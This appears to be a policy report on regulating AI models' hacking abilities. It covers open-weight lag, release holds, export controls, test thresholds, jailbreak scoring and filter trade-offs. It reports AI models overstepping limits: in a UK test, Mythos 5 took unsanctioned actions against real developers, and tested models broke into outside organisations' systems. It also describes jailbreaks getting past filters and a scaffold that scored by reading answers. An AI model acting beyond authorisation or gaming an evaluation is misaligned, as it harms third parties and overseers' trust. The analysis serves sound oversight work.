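K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. But Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in only three of ten attempts in April, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish one success from three reliably. On this test, K3, an open-weight model, came fairly close to April's best result within about three months, although it still could not complete any exploits in V8.

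The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 solved some of a set of long hacking scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved some of them in early 2026, and were still much better than K3 at keeping a long operation on track.

The government testers called their results preliminary. K3's overall score depended on ExploitBench alone, and the testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The Last Ones also has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route through the network.

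The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that K3 may be weak at exploits because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American safeguards block exploits, a developer copying American models' answers would have few exploits to learn from. This is still only a hypothesis, but if it is right, limits on closed models would also slow open-weight ones, which would strengthen the case for restrictions.

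According to Maier (2026), Moonshot said in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it had deliberately reduced the newer model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro's success on AISI's networks therefore does not show that it can match Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Anyone with the weights could try to train that skill back in.

### What a month buys

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months later, between 1 May and 1 August. A one-month hold on the company's model would cover 25 per cent of the shorter gap or 14 per cent of the longer one. The same calculation works for the limits that the US government imposed, requested or considered in 2026:

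| Limit | Length | Share of a four-month gap | Share of a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 11% | 6% |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | 15% | 8% |
| Government review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| Government review in the May draft | Up to 90 days | 74% | 42% |

These percentages can mislead because a hold takes up part of the gap without lengthening it. If the company released its model to everyone on 1 January, all defenders would have at least until 1 May to use it before an open-weight equivalent arrived. With a one-month hold, a few chosen defenders would start on 1 January and everyone else on 1 February, but the open-weight model would still arrive on 1 May.

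A hold therefore gains nothing against attackers who are willing to wait for open weights. It helps against attackers who would have used the public version in the meantime by jailbreaking it or lying about their purpose. The better the safeguards on the public version, the less a hold adds. The main exception is distillation, since a later public release could also delay developers who train their own models on its answers.

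Executive Order 14409 makes the problem worse because its review comes before trusted partners receive the model. If officials take the full month, software makers outside both the company and the government cannot use the model for repairs during the first 14 to 25 per cent of the gap.

Competing closed models can also shorten a head start. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

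OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all customers, relying on its safeguards. According to Epoch AI, no cyber catastrophe followed, and sceptics cited this as a reason to calm down about Mythos. But the absence of a catastrophe does not show whether the safeguards worked, attackers were slow to adapt, or people had overestimated the danger.

### How much defenders repair in a month

The most encouraging figure comes from Mozilla, which by 8 May, a month after the Glasswing announcement, had reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser using Mythos Preview. But nobody knows how many remain, and Mozilla is better placed than most organisations because it has its own security engineers and can send updates directly to users. A hospital may have to wait for several suppliers to release updates, then test each one before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

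Official deadlines give a rough idea of how long installation can take. CISA's default deadline for US government systems has been three weeks for bugs that attackers are already exploiting. In May, Uren reported that the agency was considering cutting this to as little as three days. A 30-day hold would leave a software maker only nine days to find a flaw, write a repair and test it if installation takes three weeks, or 27 days if installation takes three days. These deadlines are targets rather than measured times, and they apply to the most urgent bugs, so ordinary repairs probably take longer to install.

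Will Loucks, an intelligence official at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, said in July that attackers were also getting faster, exploiting known flaws sooner and needing less time to take over a network once inside. Loucks gave no figures for either change.

A calculation shows why the speed of repair matters. If an organisation repairs a fixed share *r* of its remaining flaws each month, the share left after *t* months is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The rates in these examples are invented. A browser maker that repairs half its remaining flaws each month has 50 per cent left after one month and about 6 per cent after four. A hospital that repairs 5 per cent a month has 95 per cent left after one month and 70 per cent after seven.

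An eighth month would reduce the hospital's remaining flaws from 70 to 66 per cent. Doubling its repair rate to 10 per cent would reduce them to 48 per cent within the original seven months. Faster patching therefore helps slow organisations far more than a short delay does, which is the strongest argument for putting defence first.

The calculation assumes a fixed stock of flaws, which may be wrong. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects a "vulnerability patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades. Uren expects a new wave with every new model. If most of the flaws are old and models can find nearly all of them, a single head start could have lasting benefits. If each model finds flaws that earlier models missed, defenders will need a head start every time, and organisations that patch slowly will fall further behind.

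### Why a short delay can still help

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". In the spring, the White House similarly wanted American companies and agencies to repair as many flaws as possible before adversaries had comparable models, according to Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who previously worked on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, thinks this window is valuable, though short. He wants the government to pay for defenders' access when AI companies will not, and to support testing of neglected open-source software and industrial control systems. But he also wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. His argument therefore supports using the time better than it supports holding models back. He thinks the June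 export controls risked wasting that time.

The case for a hold is stronger when defenders can concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. Attackers have historically exploited only a small share of known vulnerabilities, so repairing the worst ones in widely used software could reduce the danger far out of proportion to the number of repairs. A company like Mozilla could do a lot of this work in a month.

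A hold is also more useful when one model is far ahead of the others. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber incidents at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, sees merit in the administration's more cautious position. Officials once had days or weeks to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but models now find flaws in seconds and attackers exploit them in minutes.

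The June controls did not meet these conditions. OpenAI was already selling a model close to Mythos Preview's level, and Anthropic's shutdown cut its defensive partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may have influenced officials, though Lutnick gave a different reason for lifting the controls.

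### What export controls can do about open weights

Export controls cannot stop people from copying weights that a developer has already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The strongest open-weight models in the government tests came from China, so an American export rule could not have stopped their developers from publishing them. Publication by an American company is easier to control, but Just Security warned that export rules would force developers to check who was downloading a model. That would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. A later Just Security article argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards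 Chinese models.

The government could instead put pressure on companies that run open-weight models for customers, because large models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Few criminals own machines with that much memory, but they can rent access to one. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's earlier Opus models.

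By September the debate in Washington had turned to liability for companies that host Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Liability could make American hosts more careful about their customers, but it would do less to stop attackers who use hosts in other countries, and it would take cheap tools away from American defenders.

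Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims and keeping a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. Ferren would keep chip controls and have the Commerce Department close the loopholes through which Chinese companies get advanced American-designed chips. Chip controls could slow the training of future models, so unlike a hold on an American model, they might lengthen the gap. They can do little about existing models, and they may not affect a company for some time if it already has enough chips for its next model.

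### The exemption for open-weight models

Other outlets also report that the White House framework exempts open-weight models. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that officials told companies about the exemption at a meeting in August. POLITICO Pro's *Washington’s Fight Over Advanced AI* also describes it.

There are two practical reasons for the exemption. A voluntary American process cannot make Moonshot or Z.ai submit a model. Open-weight models also trail closed ones, so officials will usually have examined closed models with similar ability several months earlier.

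But the government has the most to gain from reviewing an open-weight model before release. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 in June and add a new classifier, but a developer can do neither once it has published a model's weights. If an American company caught up with the best closed models and planned to publish its model's weights, the government would not ask to see the model first under the reported framework. The rule could encourage a company to publish weights to avoid a review.

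Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but says their developers should have the same duties to reduce risk as other developers. This would close the gap for American companies, but the strongest open-weight models would still come from developers outside the government's reach.

PYMNTS also cites the summer's accidents as an argument against the exemption. In those accidents, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. But the models were closed, so the accidents are weak evidence about open weights. They fit better with Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, which any organisation can improve without owning a frontier model.

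Government testers can still examine open-weight models outside the framework, but often too late to influence their release. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published it. The testers reported on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due to be published, because Moonshot had put the model online first. Moonshot planned the same interval between launch and weights for K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October with the weights promised by 4 November. Defenders could therefore get up to eleven days' warning, but only because a Chinese company had chosen to put its models online before publishing the weights.

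## Can a capability threshold be measured well enough to carry a rule?

Narrow rules depend on a test score that officials can defend, since a few points may decide whether a company can sell its model. Broad controls also need evidence of hacking ability, but officials don't have to reduce it to one number. Current tests can detect a large jump in ability but are much worse at distinguishing two models of similar strength. The same model can also score very differently when testers change its tools or the amount of computing power it can use.

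### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are isolated tasks, called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as web exploitation and cryptography. Testers can easily repeat the tasks and mark them automatically. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that models may have seen published solutions to some challenges during training, and that real attackers do not get such clear instructions.

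Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can combine these skills over many hours. They are more realistic, but a failure can be hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built to simulate an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the equipment.

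Testers can also ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's model found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating system targets by itself. This is the most direct evidence of danger, but it is hard to turn into a score. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so testers cannot say what share the model found. They also cannot fairly reuse the task on next year's model, because its training data may describe the flaws.

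One of the two thresholds AI companies commonly use concerns how much a model helps a person with little expertise, but none of these tests measures that. Researchers would need a controlled trial comparing people who use the model with people who use ordinary tools such as search engines. AISI did not measure help to human attackers in its latest test (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The best public evidence is therefore about models working alone.

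### What ten attempts can show

AISI's results from spring 2026 show how hard it is to rank two similar models. Riegler and colleagues cite these figures from its comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on expert-level isolated tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Completions of the 32-step attack, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Each model came first on one test. The Decoder reported that the difference on the isolated tasks was within the margin of error. Earlier in April, AISI had published a score of 73 per cent for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. The difference between that score and Mythos Preview's later one is larger than the difference between the two models.

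The results on the simulated network are even less certain. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. This formula gives the exact 95 per cent interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten attempts, the lower end is the true rate at which 2.5 per cent of such tests would produce three or more successes, and the upper end is the rate at which 2.5 per cent would produce three or fewer.

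The interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for Mythos Preview and from about 3 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.5. They overlap so much that a cutoff between the two models would be based on noise.

More attempts would help. Suppose a rule covered any model that completed the attack in at least a quarter of its attempts. It should cover a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent and exempt one with a true rate of 20 per cent, but chance would cause some mistakes:

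| Attempts per model | 95% interval after a 30% result | Chance of wrongly covering the 20% model | Chance of wrongly exempting the 30% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 32% | 38% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 13% | 11% |
| 300 | 25% to 36% | 2% | 2% |

With ten attempts per model, the rule would misclassify each model about a third of the time. Telling the models apart reliably would take roughly 300 attempts per model.

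AISI's later results would have put GPT-5.5 over this rule's threshold. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, one more than before. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six, up from three. Even this doubling could be chance, because the interval for six in ten runs from 26 to 88 per cent and includes the earlier 30 per cent. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger, since it also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

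On AISI's newest range, the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300 attempts would cost roughly $50,000. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to running more attempts, but repeating one test 300 times only shows how well a model handles that network. AISI had just six isolated tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it warned that a larger set might contain long tasks that models find harder or easier than these six. Building more networks would improve the evidence more than repeating the same one, but it takes much more expert work.

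### A large jump is easier to see

AISI's December results are far clearer. They come from Zero Energy, the better-protected simulated network that two OpenAI models broke into. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems, and had to obtain the stored, scrambled version of an administrator's password for the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

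Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a confidence interval of 74 to 100 per cent for the success rate. Ten straight failures would put the upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol at 31 per cent. A cutoff of 50 per cent would therefore separate these models reliably, even with few attempts. But officials cannot count on such a wide gap, because they have to set a threshold before they know how the next model will score.

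It is less certain how well the result applies to real companies. Zorz lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. But the models still had to do original research and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

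A model's test results can also vary by skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 per cent on isolated tasks in both network attack and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 85 per cent. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with the strongest protection. A threshold based on network attack would show a larger advance from Sol to Astra than one based on evading detection.

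### The score belongs to a whole system

A model cannot attack a network unless other software lets it run commands, read the results and keep track of what it has tried. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness. The same model can score differently on a hacking test if the scaffold or the time limit changes.

The computing budget alone makes a large difference to a model's score. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, on each isolated task. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI says its token limit and simple scaffold artificially lower success rates on these isolated tasks. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought scores would probably keep rising with more.

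The scaffold can matter as much. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison called AgentFlow, in which one model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the scaffold. Not all of these were hacking tasks, but the same project also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser. That search took 192 specialist processors a week, so the result depended on a lot of computing power as well as good software.

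Riegler and colleagues' own experiment went to the opposite extreme, using hand-made software to help a very small model find nine planted vulnerabilities. The full system searched a program of about 550 lines for suspicious patterns, fed it hand-made attack inputs and used a standard tool to detect memory errors, all in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the model could only point to two of the faulty lines. In the full system, the only discovery the researchers credited to the model was one that another component had already made.

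This is good evidence that a combined score can credit a model with work done by other software, but it does not show how well the system would perform on real software. The researchers had revised the system five times against the same nine vulnerabilities, and one early version got a perfect score by reading the answers in the program's comments. The researchers also tested only one size of model, so they could not say whether a stronger model would need the extra software. They do not claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

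Riegler and colleagues conclude that governments should test whole systems but may still need to restrict models. A developer's test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may build a better scaffold. They acknowledge that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access. It also means a threshold needs a safety margin below the level officials fear.

A narrow rule could specify the scaffold, tools and token budget for its official test. This would treat developers equally and make results comparable. But attackers could use a different setup, so officials would need to update the test as better scaffolds appeared. Officials would also need to test new versions of a model, since Mythos Preview improved between AISI's tests without a new public release.

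### Why ability and safeguards need separate tests

Anthropic's two June models show why one score is not enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they should score the same when tested without safeguards. With safeguards, their scores could be very different, because Fable 5 blocks many requests that Mythos 5 accepts. Anthropic would gain nothing under the rule from adding safeguards if only the first test counted. But if officials relied only on the second, they could miss how much harm would follow if someone stole the weights or got past the filters.

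OpenAI's models show that ability and safeguards can improve together. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is also harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Averaging ability and safeguards into a single number would hide both changes.

Attackers can try again after a refusal, so a refusal rate doesn't measure safety either. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one. OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses other safeguards. Officials would need to have skilled people try to defeat the refusals and these other safeguards together.

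Testing a model without safeguards is itself dangerous. In July, AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models on two of its ranges. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, which targeted real developers. AISI had switched off Anthropic's classifiers for the test. A law that required such tests would also need to require secure places to run them.

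### How to score a jailbreak

Once a model is on sale, the main new evidence about its safety is often a jailbreak. In June, Anthropic and US officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the one in Fable 5 was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same thing | The jailbreak gives even experts a significant advantage |
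| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Instructions are already widely available online |

The first two criteria cover what an attacker gains, and the others cover how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4. According to Riegler and colleagues, a jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with a similar harness and no extra expert help.

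If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the Fable 5 jailbreak should score at or near zero. Under the officials' account, it would score high for capability gain and breadth. The scale cannot settle which account is correct.

The scale also measures added risk rather than total danger. If open-weight models improve, an unchanged jailbreak will score lower, even though it can do as much damage as before. That makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one company's model, since attackers could use another, but less sense for deciding how worried a government should be. Anthropic has an interest in how jailbreaks of its own models score, so an independent body would have to do the scoring before a rule could depend on it.

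### Thresholds based on computing power, words or probabilities

Governments could avoid some of these problems by basing the threshold on training computation instead, as several existing laws do. A developer can calculate it before finishing a model, and the result does not vary by chance between calculations.

But training computation is a weak indicator of hacking ability. It excludes the tokens a model uses during an attack, which strongly affect AISI's results, and the scaffold built around the model. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Riegler and colleagues point out that building a scaffold uses no training computation, so someone could greatly increase a model's hacking ability without coming under that rule.

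The Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power to decide which models need testing, then comparing those models with a reference model. This is a sensible way to use computing power, because officials could ignore thousands of small models without assuming that every large one is dangerous.

Companies' own policies define thresholds in words. OpenAI places a model in its "critical" category if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for the model. Gooding described the released model as OpenAI's first to reach it.

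Whether Astra meets OpenAI's threshold depends largely on what "hardened" means. AISI described Zero Energy as having stronger security, and Astra broke into it every time. Irregular found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Both results can be correct, but they could lead two regulators to opposite conclusions.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find similarly vague wording in other companies' policies. The policies also often don't specify whether the user is a beginner or an expert. Many compare a new model with existing AI systems, which could make each small increase in danger seem acceptable. A few policies do contain numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. An earlier OpenAI policy would have rated a model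 high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks, but the company later removed this measure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers judged written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its policy. But a regulator would have to rely on the written commitments, and these policies contain little that it could enforce.

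Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with risk estimates calculated using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain factor, such as a model's ability or the strength of its safeguards, and arrows show how one factor affects another. Researchers assign probabilities using test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion, then update the network when new evidence arrives.

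An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose experts think there is a 40 per cent chance that a model can break into well-defended networks, and a 20 per cent chance that attackers can easily get past its safeguards. They put the yearly chance of a serious attack at 10 per cent if both are true, 2 per cent if the model has the ability but its safeguards hold, and 1 per cent if it lacks the ability. The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90 per cent of the time and other models pass 15 per cent of the time. Later, someone publishes a jailbreak.

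| Evidence | Chance that the model has the ability | Yearly chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | 2.0% |
| After the model passes | 80% | 3.1% |
| After the jailbreak | 80% | 8.2% |

If the government's limit were 5 per cent, the model could stay on sale after the test but not after the jailbreak. The method combines ability and safeguards without simply averaging them. But if the experts had put the chance of an attack when the model is capable and its safeguards fail at 5 per cent instead of 10, the final estimate would be 4.2 per cent and the model could stay on sale. Too few serious AI-run attacks have occurred to show which guess is better.

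Jackson and colleagues use AI-assisted phishing as their case study and do not offer a finished threshold. They expect early networks to answer only fairly narrow questions. For now, the method would be more useful for showing officials which assumptions drive a decision than for making the decision automatically.

### Secret and published benchmarks

Developers want to see the test that could keep their models off the market. A published benchmark lets them check their models early and lets outsiders find mistakes in it. But developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and models may eventually score too high for it to distinguish them.

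The public benchmark ExploitBench has already reached this point. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, but only 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the company's figures. The model may have learned about the older vulnerabilities during training, or the newer ones may be harder. A legal threshold of 60 per cent would cover Astra under the original benchmark and exempt it under the new one, so officials who replace old tasks would also have to reset the threshold.

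A secret benchmark, such as the classified American one, lasts longer and does not give attackers a list of useful exercises, but its errors are harder to find. The public knows about AISI's router mistake and the answers in Riegler and colleagues' program because the testers disclosed them. If a similar mistake in the American benchmark gave a model too high a score, the model's developer might never learn why officials had covered it.

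A government could keep only the individual tasks secret and publish the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the margin of error. AISI already publishes much of this information about its ranges. A developer could not learn from these details exactly how to pass, but could use them to estimate its model's score and challenge a result based on too few attempts. Independent experts with security clearance could check the secret tasks.

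### What licensing would change

Broad licensing does not need a precise cutoff. Officials could consider a model's results on isolated tasks and in simulated networks together with its real discoveries and its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers not to decide from a single test whether a model has crossed a threshold. Officials could also respond to evidence that no benchmark covered, such as a new kind of attack.

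Broad controls would still rely on the same tests, and because licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, uncertain results would count against the developer. Suppose an agency wanted 95 per cent confidence that a model completed a simulated attack less than 5 per cent of the time. The model would have to fail 59 times in a row. The agency would still refuse a licence about 45 per cent of the time to a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent.

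An agency could avoid such results by using its judgement, but its decisions would then be harder for developers to predict and for courts to review. Officials used their judgement about Fable 5 in June, and the public still cannot tell whether they were right about the jailbreak. A licensing law could require written reasons and published evidence, but the more precisely it specified how officials should weigh that evidence, the more it would resemble a narrow rule.

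A narrow rule could also allow for uncertainty without giving officials unlimited discretion. It could exempt a model whose whole margin of error lay below the threshold and cover one whose whole margin lay above it. If the margin included the threshold, the rule could require more attempts and tests on other networks, with a brief limit on release while officials ran them. With a threshold of 25 per cent, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have fallen into this middle group in April. With a threshold of 50 per cent on Zero Energy, the rule would have covered GPT-6.2 Astra after 12 attempts.

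## How each approach affects defenders and ordinary users

A developer can limit a model with strong hacking ability by selling it to everyone with strict filters, giving it only to vetted defenders, or withdrawing it. Anthropic did all three in 2026, sometimes by choice and sometimes under government pressure. Narrow rules mostly lead to filters or vetted access, while broad controls can also lead to withdrawal, which affects the most people.

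### General release with strict filters

When Fable 5 went on sale in June, its classifiers blocked clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic then added what it calls a safety margin, a group of probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block.

The margin makes jailbreaks less useful because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the probably harmless tasks. Anthropic believes this happened in June.

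Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra refusals to frustrate people, but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities to the public. The classifier it added after Amazon's report caused even more false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* noted that Anthropic admitted this. Anthropic did not say how many more there were.

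A false alarm may do very little harm on simple tasks, since the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. But a programmer with a difficult bug may have turned to Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 had already failed.

### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

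In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share *s* of harmful requests and a share *f* of harmless ones, the harmful share of everything it blocks is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In this example it is about 1 per cent. The table compares this filter with two others, also invented:

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
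|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Wider margin: catches 100%, wrongly blocks 2% | 100 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| More precise: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |

The wider margin stops one more harmful request and blocks 9,999 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the harmful request would have helped someone shut down a hospital's network, but not if it would only have found a minor, well-known flaw.

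False alarms also affect security researchers and programmers much more than people asking for recipes, who will rarely set off a filter for hacking. If 20,000 of the million requests concerned security or debugging, and all the false alarms fell on those, the filter would block about half of the harmless requests in that group. An overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent could therefore make the model almost useless to a security researcher.

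If governments set conditions on safeguards by looking only at how many harmful requests a filter catches, the developer's easiest response is to block more borderline requests, including legitimate ones. Anthropic published a success rate for blocking the method in Amazon's report, but no matching figure for false alarms. A narrow rule could require developers to provide both figures.

### What security firms told CyberScoop

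Users of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 told CyberScoop that safeguards hindered their defensive work but did not seriously obstruct it. Eran Kinsbruner, a vice president at the software security firm Checkmarx, complained that under one restriction, users could scan files on their own computers but not code stored on sites such as GitHub. He thought this made little sense for a company whose customers keep their code in thousands of online repositories.

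Cost was also a problem, and for a small organisation it could be a bigger obstacle than a filter. Kinsbruner described a scan of a medium-sized project that used nearly all of its token allowance in 26 minutes and produced only a list of possible threats.

Other firms were happier. Cato Networks, a member of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, uses GPT-5.5 and later models to check its code before release and decide which bugs to fix first. It would not say how many bugs the models had found. John Hopper of SpecterOps, an identity security company, liked that the newer models work longer without help, because one person can then supervise more AI agents. These are the impressions of three companies that sell security products, so they are better evidence of what problems defenders meet than of how common those problems are.

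Verification can remove many of the blocks. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Anthropic's results from October show how much difference approval makes. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 50 hacking tasks under different levels of access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026):

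| Customer's access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access, for work such as incident response and checking vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated attacks | 0 of 50 |

The model completed 34 tasks with Red Team Access, the same number as with no safeguards. Approved testers therefore lose nothing on this benchmark. But someone who obtained Red Team Access by fraud would also have met no blocks on these tasks, so keeping attackers out depends almost entirely on the identity check.

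Anthropic required applicants to the programme to let it retain their data, which is awkward for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. In July the programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, so it could not help a researcher whom Fable 5's filters had blocked.

### Differential access

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that developers deliberately give defenders better access than attackers. It calls this differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes three levels, which become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous:

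- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages important defenders to use them.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk abilities. The developer controls who receives them and gives priority to certain defenders.
- **Deny by Default** is for abilities as strong as those of a government's hackers. Only a few selected defenders receive them.

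A developer would test the model, decide what it wanted defenders to achieve, and then assess possible users. It would consider how safely each organisation could use the model and how much other people depend on that organisation's security. A large software maker would rate highly on both. Many people depend on a hospital's security, but the hospital may have nobody who can run the model safely.

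IAPS therefore wants governments to help as well, with grants, training and technical assistance for sectors likely to fall behind. Governments could also offer AI-based security services directly, so a hospital could benefit from a restricted model without having access to it.

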